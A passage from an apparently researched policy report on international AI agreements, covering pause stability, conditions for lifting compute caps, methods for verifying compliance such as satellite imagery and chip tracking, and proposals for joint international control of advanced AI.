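Even if research stopped completely, a halt could become less stable as countries gained more chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. At first the follower would need twelve months to catch up in secret. This is longer than its original lag because it had made most of its progress by copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes.

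Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months during the pause. A cheater could therefore work faster as the pause went on, and after two years the follower would need only 5.7 months to catch up. The leader would have less time to detect cheating and respond, so it would have to pay for closer monitoring. Once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, adequate monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to at least one side. In Gan's example, this happens after about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last almost 32 months. If it cost twice as much, the agreement would not be worth signing.

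These dates depend on payoffs that Gan assumed, so they do not predict how long a real agreement would last. The mechanism still matters for any plan that pauses training but lets chip production continue. One example is Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, in which the United States and China would pause from 2035 to 2040, once AI had reached the level of top human experts. The MIRI draft partly addresses the problem by letting the Executive Council limit yearly chip production. A strict limit would make the agreement last longer in Gan's model, but it would also leave fewer chips for the permitted uses that are supposed to make the halt tolerable.

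### Deciding when to lift the limits

Scher and colleagues would keep the limits until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Their possible conditions include a years-long record of success in alignment research, a consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious global AI project. They leave the details open. Finke examines how an agreement could turn such aims into a "relaxation condition", a test that the world must pass before the parties raise the cap. He judges possible conditions by four criteria:

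- **Accuracy:** whether the condition is met only when the risks have really fallen, even if companies try to game it.
- **Verifiability:** whether everyone can agree that it has been met.
- **Sovereignty:** whether a state that changes its mind has an acceptable way out.
- **Precedent:** whether similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements.

Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ranking depends on what governments believe. If they take the dangers more seriously, they should care less about the last three. If they expect large benefits from AI, accuracy becomes more valuable, because it lets them resume development as soon as it is safe.

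| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition in the text | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

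Only progress on safety and preparedness scores high on accuracy, but nobody has agreed how to measure it. One option is to require a capable model that testers cannot trick into producing harmful output. Finke describes a trial in which no tester succeeded on all ten test cases in 3,000 hours of testing altogether. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A government relying on the first result would have lifted the limits too early.

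Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The plan is modelled on the Vienna Convention of 1985, under which countries agreed to study the ozone layer before committing to specific cuts in harmful gases. But Finke would impose the AI limits from the start, because AI advances much faster than the ozone layer thinned.

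This plan and the MIRI draft have opposite defaults. Under Finke's plan, a country that wanted to resume racing could reject every proposed condition and wait for the agreement to expire, so the halt might end too soon. Under the MIRI draft, the limits have no end date and the Executive Council can change them only by consensus, so either the United States or China could block any change and the halt might never end.

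The two proposals also treat withdrawal differently. Finke bases his four months' notice on how quickly an outsider could build a frontier data centre. He assumes that the cap is high enough to require one, and that parties cannot reliably predict or prevent the outsider's chip purchases. His calculation does not apply to the MIRI cap, which 1,000 H100s could reach in about twelve days. Scher and colleagues require twelve months' notice and would also make a departing state surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. It is hard to imagine the United States or China doing this, and a great power that wanted to leave would probably break the agreement instead.

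### Could governments agree to it?

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for a halt does not yet exist, but they expect it to grow as leaders understand the danger. Barnett warns that several obstacles may grow too. AI companies are gaining money and influence, and will probably lobby against restraint. People may resist limits on AI more as they come to rely on it at work and at home. Chips are also spreading to more countries. He recommends that governments start tracking chips and developing ways to monitor them now, since this would cost little and keep a later halt possible.

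Some chips are already hard to find. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. They think intelligence agencies could locate a data centre with 10,000 chips, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect serious difficulty with one below 100. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could exceed the cap within two weeks, but it would need about 16 years to match the largest training runs of 2025 using the same methods. If the compute needed fell tenfold each year, then after three years the same cluster could match those runs in about six days. Small hidden clusters are therefore tolerable only if the limits on research hold.

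### Could anyone enforce it against a great power?

The United States and China could each veto an inspection on their own territory, or a finding that they had broken the rules. The Soviet Union insisted on keeping a similar protection in 1946. To avoid the veto, the MIRI draft lets any party with credible evidence take protective action on its own, which the Council reviews afterwards. But if China were cheating, the United States would still have to choose, as under MAIM, between attacking a nuclear power and letting it continue. Under the draft, governments would promise not to treat a justified attack as a provocation, but a government whose data centres had been attacked might well ignore that promise.

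Barnett replies that leaders who were worried enough to halt their own AI would probably be worried enough to enforce the halt. This is plausible when an agreement begins, but harder to assume of a later leader who is less worried or who thinks the other side has already cheated. The agreement would still improve on MAIM in one respect, because a training run above 10²⁴ operations is a much clearer violation than "fully autonomous" research.

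The draft treaty's dispute procedure may also be too slow to stop a violation. In theory, the largest known data centre could repeat one of the largest training runs of 2025 in about four days, while an accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. Parties could act sooner in an emergency, and inspectors on site might notice the run immediately. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying the world's AI chips and chip factories could lengthen the time needed for a breakout to a decade or more, but they prefer to keep the benefits of existing AI. They also suggest that the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's data centres. The switches would make cheating harder, but each country would have to trust the other not to use them in an unrelated crisis.

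### Would the halt ever end?

Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last for decades, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. Supporters of a shorter or later pause answer that researchers may learn more by studying capable models, and could use those models to speed up safety work. They also fear that a long agreement would collapse when governments changed. Scher and colleagues reply that early AI systems used for safety research may be too weak to solve the hardest problems or too untrustworthy to rely on, and that leaders who prepare for a long halt can still choose a shorter one.

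That choice would need the consent of every Council member, and a member that benefited from the halt could refuse. A long halt would also demand almost perfect control of research. Even if the compute needed for a given capability only halved each year, after twenty years a training run at the original cap could achieve what would have taken a million times as much compute at the start. The parties would have to keep lowering the cap and searching for smaller and smaller clusters, while hoping that no one had found a method that made the chips unnecessary.

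## Checking whether states keep an agreement

To know whether a country is keeping to a compute cap, the other parties must find out where its AI chips are, what those chips are doing and whether it has hidden any. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break this down into four claims that inspectors would have to confirm:

1. Developers really carried out the training runs they declared.
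2. Those runs followed the rules.
3. The declared data centres did no other large computing job.
4. The country has no undeclared data centre, or scattered collection of chips, that could do such a job.

A government that wants to cheat will look for the claim that inspectors check least well. If inspectors have a 95% chance of catching a forbidden run in a declared data centre but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre, the government will hide its chips.

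### How small a site could break the cap

MIRI's draft treaty limits a run to 10²⁴ operations. If each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 1,000 chips would reach that limit in about 29 days. Sixteen chips, the most the draft lets anyone keep together without monitoring, would need about five years. MIRI gives a figure of two years because it assumes that each chip does about two and a half times as much useful work.

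The table combines this calculation with estimates of power use and appearance, mostly from *How to Catch a GPU*.

| Chips (H100 or equivalent) | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Power | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 100 MW | A very large site with many cooling towers |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 10 MW | Cooling towers that are unusual for a building of its size |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 1 MW | Cooling units like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
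| 100 | 9.5 months | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 16 | 5 years | 0.016 MW | Nothing distinctive |

A government could break the MIRI limit in a year with about 80 chips. Satellites reliably find undisguised sites with about 10,000 chips or more. A site just below that size could perform 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, more than a hundred times the limit.

Satellites alone might therefore be enough to enforce a much higher cap. Two of the proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* would set the cap at 10²⁷ operations, which 10,000 chips would take about eight years to reach. To enforce a cap of 10²⁴, inspectors also need ways to find chips that satellites miss.

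### Satellite images and electricity records

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a large data centre needs massive cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes this equipment as hard to hide. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) studies one of the largest AI data centres in China using the site's cooling equipment as evidence.

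Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has three zones of almost identical three-storey buildings. One zone had far fewer cooling towers than the others, so Cottier and Bye concluded that it probably held no powerful AI chips. For four buildings in the other zones, they estimated from the type, size and number of cooling units that the computers inside could draw a total of 286 megawatts. Water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured "ghosts" left by moving fans in the images suggested that three of the buildings were running. They used Huawei's chip sales in the months before each building opened to infer which chips it probably contained.

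The running buildings had an estimated computing capacity equal to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000. This roughly fourfold uncertainty hardly matters for a cap of 10²⁴ operations, because the site could reach the cap within a day at either end of the range.

Horinger is weaker evidence about sites that a government wants to hide. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* reports that Huawei had published information about its servers and that construction began after an official ceremony. The pictures also cannot show what the chips are computing.

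Searching a whole country for data centres is harder than studying a known site. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an image-recognition program that identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that sites below 100 megawatts may be too obscure to find and could together hold a lot of compute. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) maps more than 1,000 Chinese facilities and notes that published estimates of the country's total data-centre capacity differ by a factor of fifteen.

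Electricity records could help inspectors find hidden data centres, which draw a steady load day and night. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories do the same, and millions of ordinary businesses each use at least as much power as a site with 100 chips. Inspectors would also need to get the records from utilities in the country they suspect. *How to Catch a GPU* cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state deliberately conceals them, although it describes sites at the upper end of that range as difficult to hide.

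### Production records and smuggled chips

Inspectors could instead follow chips from the factory. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A secret factory for frontier chips isn't feasible today. Officials could register each new chip, follow it to a data centre and later check random samples.

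Chips already sold are harder to track. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but has located only 15% of them in specific data centres, partly because it looked only for large sites. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that even after more tracing, around a million chips would remain unaccounted for, and 1% of those could reach the cap in three days.

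Some chips have also reached China despite American export controls. On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were bringing computers with Nvidia chips into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time Huang had acknowledged the problem. McGuire's *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026) notes that senators also wanted to know how many chips had arrived and by what route.

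Much of the hearing recorded in Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, concerned Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang denied having believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China and promised to investigate recent media reports about it. Nvidia has developed a tool called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, but Huang conceded that no company could stop smuggling alone. Sales records are a poor starting point for a register if the manufacturer cannot be sure where its chips end up.

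A register of locations would also miss some users. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that lawmakers worry Chinese companies could use restricted chips remotely, in data centres abroad. An agreement would therefore have to cover cloud companies' customers as well as chip owners.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, notes that the United States might not need international cooperation if chip controls and strong cybersecurity preserved its lead. Smuggling makes it harder to rely on chip controls. It is less clear how well current smuggling predicts compliance with a treaty, because China has no duty to enforce American export controls but would have promised to help track chips under an agreement. But China would also have to declare the chips already smuggled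 in, and its rivals could not check that number without knowing independently how many there were.

### Checking declared data centres

Inspectors who can enter a data centre can count the chips, look for hidden rooms and install tamper-evident cameras, much as nuclear inspectors do, but counting chips does not reveal what the chips are computing.

Power meters could give a first indication of undeclared work, since chips that use more electricity than the declared work requires are probably doing something else as well. But 10,000 chips perform about 10²⁵ operations in a month. If the measurements have a 10% margin of error, an operator could hide 10²⁴ operations, as many as the largest training run the cap allows. Baker and colleagues think meters and other external devices best suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing.

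Network taps would provide more detail. A tap copies a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers, and inspectors compare the sample with what the declared work should produce. The most thorough taps would require manufacturers to redesign the networking hardware next to the chips. Taps fail if the operator encrypts the traffic and doesn't give inspectors the key.

Inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. The developer would provide its code, data and copies of the model saved at various points, and inspectors would rerun some segments to see whether they got approximately the same results. If inspectors repeat a random 50 of 1,000 segments and the developer falsified 50, they have a 93% chance of picking at least one falsified segment. If it falsified only 10, the chance is 40%. A developer might also invent a training history designed to pass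 the test, and researchers are still looking for reliable ways to catch this.

AI chips could also keep records of their own work. With a feature called secure boot, a chip runs only approved basic software, which could sign a record of each job. These records would give inspectors the clearest view, but hackers have often defeated features like secure boot. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who used a laptop to defeat a certified Intel security component. Manufacturers usually cannot fix hardware flaws in chips they have already sold, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

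If none of these methods gives a clear answer, inspectors could have the chips switched off, as MIRI's draft provides. A treaty could therefore begin before the better devices were ready, but it would cost the parties more because more chips would stand idle.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and spies

Large AI projects need many people, any of whom might reveal a violation. Baker and colleagues count 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each person independently had a 1% chance of reporting a forbidden project, the chance of at least one report would be 94% for a team of 287 and 18% for a team of 20.

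A government would also choose loyal people and watch them closely, so their decisions would not be independent. Large programmes can stay hidden, as the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme did. AI may make secrecy easier by doing work that once required hundreds of engineers, although people would still have to build and maintain the data centres.

Formal whistleblower programmes could make employees more likely to report violations by offering rewards and regular private meetings with inspectors. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for contradictions in their answers. Intelligence agencies can intercept messages and recruit informants without the consent of the government they are monitoring. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies rather than its own inspectors. But other parties to an agreement may find intelligence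 from national agencies hard to check.

These methods would be especially important for limits on research, which can require far fewer chips than a large training run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check such limits, including search warrants and reviews of training code, but some are not ready to use.

### What is ready and what is not

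| Method | What it could establish | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Location and rough size of large sites | Ready for undisguised sites above about 10,000 chips |
| Production tracking | Where new chips go | Feasible now if the few key suppliers cooperate |
| On-site inspection | Number of chips, and whether they are switched off | Feasible now if governments admit inspectors |
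| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Any kind of violation | Ready, but of unknown reliability |
| Power sensors and repeated training segments | Whether declared work is genuine and complete | Needs research and computers that both sides trust |
| Network taps | Whether chips did only the declared work | Pilots under way; the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Security features on chips | What each chip did | Early versions exist, but are probably hackable |

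Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could already verify an agreement to pool AI resources, but not one that regulates what data centres compute. They think the second kind could become verifiable within five years if governments made a serious effort. One approach would be to install special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres and build a separate data centre that both sides trust to analyse the results. They are much less hopeful about verifying agreements on AI-enabled weapons, because armed forces would have to reveal too much.

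Progress since then has been limited. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that several tools that treaty proposals depend on, such as compute meters on chips and cryptographic proof of how a model was trained, do not yet exist in an adequate form. A lack of funding may be one reason. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for one leading type of monitoring hardware in 2024 and another $2 million to $10 million announced for related work in 2025.

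In July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. Two pilots described in Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* are testing some of these tools. Amodo, a hardware company, is combining network taps with repeated computations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. A government-funded team is trying to cheat servers run by Lucid Computing, a startup, and publishes its failures as well as its successes. Amodo describes the equipment but gives no results, so the pilots do not yet show that either system would withstand a determined government.

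Most of this work concerns chips that inspectors already know about. For example, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) covers monitoring the data that enters and leaves a cluster, but explicitly excludes undeclared computers. Yet verification will probably fail first at hidden sites, according to *How to Catch a GPU*.

### Keeping secrets from inspectors

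Inspectors would need information about the model weights, code and data that companies and armed forces most want to protect. Baker and colleagues propose analysing it on a small computer cluster that both sides guard. The inspecting country would supply the chips and make sure nobody tampered with them. The country under inspection would control everything that left the room, and might release only a single answer, such as "pass" or "fail".

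The monitoring devices could also contain hidden equipment for spying or sabotage. Both sides could agree on simple designs, take apart a random sample and keep the devices off the internet. These precautions would take a lot of work because inspectors might need one sensor for every chip.

Revealing where data centres are would make them easier to attack. The same problem helped defeat international control of atomic energy in 1946. The United States and the Soviet Union later told each other where their nuclear bases were, so rivals can accept this kind of exposure. But their nuclear forces could survive an attack, while a data centre is a large fixed target. A government that feared sabotage might want other states to promise not to sabotage its data centres before it handed over a list.

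### Scattered sites and more efficient training

A state could cheat by dividing a training run among sites too small for satellites to detect. Ten containers with 100 chips each could reach 10²⁴ operations in 29 days if they worked together as efficiently as a single cluster, or in two months if they lost half their efficiency. Harack and colleagues assume almost no loss of efficiency, so that their plans will still work if distributed training improves.

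Some verification methods still work when a state scatters its chips across many sites. Production records cover chips wherever they go, and more sites usually mean more people who might reveal them. The main problem is chips already missing from the records, because inspectors would have to find them one container at a time.

Better training methods have a similar effect. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, inspectors who once had to find sites with 10,000 chips must find sites with 1,000. Monitoring declared chips becomes more expensive but still works, since inspectors can check each one.

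Baker and colleagues doubt that verification could prevent violations indefinitely. They see it as a way to oversee the most capable systems while governments prepare defences against abilities that will eventually spread. Such temporary oversight suits a pause of a few years much better than the decades-long halt that MIRI thinks may be necessary.

### Would there be time to respond?

Even a reliable warning is useful only if it comes well before breakout. A hidden site with 1,000 chips reaches the MIRI cap in 29 days. If a whistleblower comes forward on day 10 and confirming the report takes two weeks, the other parties have five days left to act.

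A state that broke the cap would still need time to train a frontier model. To match the largest training runs of 2025 with the same methods, 10,000 chips would need four years, while a hidden site as large as Horinger would need about six months. The most urgent task is therefore to rule out very large hidden sites, which are also the easiest to detect.

A country that builds a new site gives more warning. At Horinger, about 20 months passed between the first land clearing and the opening of the first building. Finke bases the notice period on a build that took four months, but the fastest build planned for a site that uses a gigawatt of power would take 12 months.

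Declared data centres leave other states the least time to respond to a violation because the chips are already installed. A site with 100,000 chips could break the cap in seven hours, so monthly inspections would be far too slow, and cameras and power sensors would have to monitor the site continuously. A government could also expel the inspectors and start training openly. Other states would know at once, but they would still have to stop it, and a site of that size could match the largest training runs of 2025 in less than five months.

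Verification could also help a pause last longer. In Gan's model, growing stocks of chips gradually undermine a pause, but the pause can last about 25 months instead of 19 if both countries carry out matching, verified safety research.

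## Placing advanced AI under joint international control

Inspection is hard partly because every government wants to keep its country's AI projects secret. If states built advanced AI together, each would have staff inside the project and would learn of a breakthrough when the others did. They would still have to search for hidden data centres, but anyone who trained a frontier model outside the project would be breaking the rules, whatever the model was for. The Baruch Plan relied on the same idea for atomic energy.

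Researchers have proposed several forms of joint international control over advanced AI since 2023. Some would create a joint laboratory, while others would leave development with national companies and share only the rules and the benefits.

### A laboratory for the whole world

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed the most complete monopoly on advanced AI. The consortium would be the only organisation allowed to train a model with more than about 10²⁴ operations, the same figure as in MIRI's later draft treaty. Members would make cloud companies block larger training runs and would deny chips to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

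MIRI's treaty would stop work above the limit everywhere, whereas MAGIC would continue it in one place. MAGIC's researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's best, and redesign them so that people could understand and limit their behaviour. They would build a more capable model only after proving the previous one safe. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that there is little evidence yet for such designs, so in practice MAGIC might nearly halt development.

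Any country could join and share the benefits, starting with scientific results such as new medicines, which are easy to pass on. The laboratory would work in strict secrecy, with no internet connection, and researchers who leaked its work could go to prison. To reconcile open membership with secrecy, many countries would follow the ban on outside development, but only a small, vetted group would do the research. Singapore is one suggested site because it has good relations with both the United States and China.

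*Taking control* (2023) says the consortium would give the world "democratic oversight" of dangerous AI, but the proposal sets no voting rules, and the claim is hard to judge without knowing who would vote. The proposal also does not address whether governments would agree to it.

### The CERN model

Other proposals take their name from CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European countries founded together in the 1950s. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage favours a "CERN for AI" that would develop the technology safely and in the global interest, but doubts whether this is the right overall plan.

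*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a laboratory with the narrower aim of making Europe a leader in trustworthy AI. The European Union and its closest neighbours would found it with Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Votes would depend partly on how much each country invested, and major decisions would need a large majority. Partial members could join later but would work only on less sensitive research. A member that passed on technology without permission could lose its votes or its membership.

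Other developers would not have to stop their work, so this laboratory would add a competitor to the race, and probably a weak one. Petropoulos and colleagues estimate that it would cost €30–35 billion over three years, while Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025. They reply that DeepSeek did well with relatively few resources.

CERN is also an imperfect precedent because it publishes its results, and no member could use them to dominate the others.

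### The Intelsat model

Communications satellites had more commercial and strategic value than particle physics, and countries still shared them. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries set up Intelsat in 1964 to own a global satellite system. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, but important decisions needed another 12.5% from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so it needed some European support. On certain questions, the extra share needed fell to 8.5% after sixty days, so the Europeans could not block a decision indefinitely.

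The negotiations took two years, and Intelsat covered the whole world by 1969. From 1973, new agreements capped the American share of the votes at 40%.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies this model to AI. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the others are essential to the chip industry. Taiwan could join only later, despite its chip factories, because making it a founder might keep China out. China could join as an ordinary investor.

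Votes would be proportional to ownership. The United States would own 52%, the other founders 15% together and later investors 23%, while the project would reserve 10% for all countries that kept its rules. The United States could therefore decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what goals to give it, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders.

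The founders' consent would be a more important check than the two-thirds requirement. Companies could invest but not vote, so if they bought the whole 23% and only countries' shares counted, the United States would hold about 68% of the votes, enough to meet the two-thirds requirement alone. It would still need the consent of five of the other founders, so any four of them could block it, although four average founders would together own only 7.5% of the project.

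Votes would mean little if the United States could seize the project. Forethought therefore proposes putting half the data centres in other founding countries and giving every founder's leaders access to kill switches. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights so that unlocking them required at least two thirds of the founders. But chips normally need the unlocked weights to run a model, so the United States might be able to copy them from a data centre on its own soil while the model was running.

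The plan would also speed up AI development, because the project would pay one or more AI companies to carry out training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they otherwise would. Members would need the project's permission to train models above 10²⁷ operations, about twice the size of the largest runs of 2025. Forethought accepts faster progress in exchange for a lead that the project could use to slow down at dangerous moments. This resembles Aschenbrenner's strategy, except that allies would share some control, and China might have the same reasons to sabotage it.

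### Sharing rules instead of a laboratory

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies negotiate common safety standards, which each government would apply to its own companies. O'Keefe doubts that states would let an international body regulate their AI industries directly. Inspectors from a central organisation and from other member states would check that each government enforced the standards. Members would share the benefits of AI, especially with poorer countries, and would keep chips and dangerous models from states that refused the rules. Most states could join, and those expelled would lose access to frontier AI.

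The plan works best if private companies do most of the AI development and governments regulate them honestly. O'Keefe admits that governments may be lenient with companies they consider important for national security, and that getting governments to regulate their own AI projects may be even harder. If China succeeds in making its own chips, the threat of cutting off supplies will also lose much of its force unless China is a member.

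In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" that would require less of its members. The leading AI states and companies would agree on ways to make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, such as digital watermarks or separate hardware. This would make it harder to pass off a weapons programme as ordinary business, and easier to negotiate limits on particular weapons. Members would impose stricter conditions on everyone else. Companies might join for fear of losing customers, just as American chemical firms supported the Chemical Weapons Convention when exclusion threatened to cost them $600 million a year.

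Vaynman and Volpe think the cartel could work only if cheating brought a small, short-lived advantage and the first state to build AGI could not use it to eliminate its adversaries. The cartel might make the world safer under those conditions, but it does not address the danger that most of the other plans are meant to prevent, which is that AI will give one state a decisive advantage.

| Plan | Members | Votes | Chips and models | Benefits |
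|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Any country | Not specified | Only the consortium trains above 10²⁴ operations | Shared among members |
| European CERN for AI | EU and close partners | Partly by investment | The laboratory has its own; others keep theirs | Mainly for members' research and industry |
| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders, then other investors | By ownership; US holds 52% | Founders host the data centres and hold parts of the weights | Profits for investors, and a share for countries that keep the rules |
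| Chips for Peace | US and allies, then most willing states | Not specified | Companies and states keep them | Cheap access, computing capacity or cash, especially for poorer countries |
| AI cartel | Leading AI states and companies | Not specified | Companies and states keep them | Markets and military technology for those that comply |

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) combines these approaches, pairing national regulation and two international institutions with a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would develop frontier AI.

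### An organisation that every member can stop

A proposal from 2026 combines joint control with the threat of sabotage. States would create an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR) and gather most of the world's frontier computing power at a few guarded sites, starting with existing data centres. All AI research using more than a set amount of compute would take place there, and that amount would fall as training became more efficient. Members could run the organisation's models for approved purposes on chips it monitored, and would share the technologies these models invented.

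The IOCCR would control how states use AI as well as how they train it. Two countries with equally good models could still compete to automate their armies and industries, and the one that removed human checks sooner might get ahead. Neither a cap on training nor ordinary MAIM would prevent this. Monitoring would let members see what their rivals were doing with AI, so they would have less reason to take such risks. Shares of computing power would also come to reflect population and need, which would favour India over the United States.

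The organisation's government is modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community. In 1951 France, West Germany and four neighbours agreed to put their coal and steel, the raw materials of their recent wars, under a common authority. The authority could act quickly, but ministers from the member states could restrain it on key decisions and a parliamentary assembly could dismiss it. It began work little more than two years after France suggested the idea. That speed is encouraging, but the six countries were on the same side in the Cold War and West Germany was still under Allied occupation. The United States and China would have to agree to a common authority as rivals, and both would be giving up a lead over everyone else.

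If a member broke the rules, the response would grow more severe in three stages:

1. The IOCCR would restrict the member's access to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to computing power.
2. A minority of members, perhaps 30%, could switch off the chips remotely.
3. In an extreme case, a single state could attack the site. Data centres would stand far from cities to limit the number of deaths.

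These stages make up "multi-sovereign" MAIM, which the organisation enforces in the first stage and its members enforce in the other two. Ordinary MAIM relies on great powers threatening each other's separate projects. In the multi-sovereign version, even small members would have a say in whether to use the switch, and members could also use the switch against the IOCCR if its leaders or a group of states took over the organisation. Switching off a site by an agreed procedure destroys nothing and is less likely to start a war than a secret cyberattack. But states must first hand over most of their best chips, whereas the simplest form of MAIM needs no agreement.

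### Do more hands on the switch make it safer?

It depends mainly on how many members must act together. Suppose the IOCCR has twenty members. If a project is dangerous, each has a 60% chance of voting to stop it, and if it is harmless, each has a 10% chance of doing so by mistake. If they judge independently, the chances are as follows:

| Members needed | Chance of stopping a dangerous project | Chance of stopping a harmless one |
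|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost 100% | 88% |
| 6 (30%) | 99.8% | 1.1% |
| 11 (a majority) | 76% | Almost 0 |
| 20 (all) | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

A threshold of 30% catches nearly every dangerous project, while requiring unanimity would make the switch useless. With the 30% threshold, however, if the members voted every month on a harmless project, the chance of at least one needless shutdown in five years would be about 49%.

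Real governments would not judge independently, because many would rely on the same few intelligence agencies and allies would tend to vote together. If five members always followed a sixth, the sixth could operate the switch alone. A group falling behind might also threaten a shutdown to win concessions. This threat would be powerful because companies and hospitals might depend on finished models, and the IOCCR would control most of the chips that run them. Separate switches for training and everyday use would make the threat less harmful.

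Missile strikes have no such threshold. Rendall and colleagues warn of a "unilateralist's curse" in AI development, where the least cautious developer decides how much risk everyone runs. With strikes, the most alarmed government would decide whether to attack. The first row of the table shows what happens when any one member can act alone. A mistaken strike is also much worse than a mistaken shutdown. Forethought's kill switches raise a milder form of the problem if any founder may use them without asking the others.

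The chips would also have to sit on some country's territory. The host country could surround the site with troops and try to disable the switch, and the other members would again have to threaten an attack on a sovereign state. A switch built into the chips would be harder to remove, but it would have to withstand tampering by engineers with plenty of time and physical access.

### What other states could do

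States without a leading AI industry have more influence over chips than over models. Besides the Netherlands and Taiwan, home to ASML and TSMC, Japan, South Korea, Germany and Britain supply essential equipment or designs. Forethought lists several threats that such countries could make if the United States insisted on building AGI alone:

- They could refuse to supply chips or chipmaking machines, or sell them to China instead.
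- They could close their markets to American AI products.
- They could forbid their citizens to work on American projects.
- They could start their own AGI programme, as European countries created Airbus to compete with American aircraft makers.

They could also offer money, researchers, sites for data centres and a guaranteed place at the front of the queue for chips.

Forethought admits that many of these threats sound unlikely today, but expects governments to behave differently if they believe superintelligence is close. But refusing to sell chipmaking machines limits only future production, and doesn't affect the chips American companies already have. These countries therefore have the most leverage early on, when their governments are least worried, and may have lost much of it by the time they want to use it. Most of them also depend on the United States for their defence.

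Middle powers would bargain better as a group. The Europeans negotiated together over Intelsat, partly because their technology was too weak for a rival system. Forethought wants a few democracies to form a coalition before they approach Washington. The IOCCR proposal gives this task to France, Britain and the European Union. The coalition might begin with their largest economies, or with just Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, and later bring in Canada, Japan or South Korea. Even without either superpower, it could use its place in the supply chain to demand access to frontier models, and might mediate between Washington and Beijing. However, the proposal warns that China could become more likely to attack if a coalition gave the United States a large lead.

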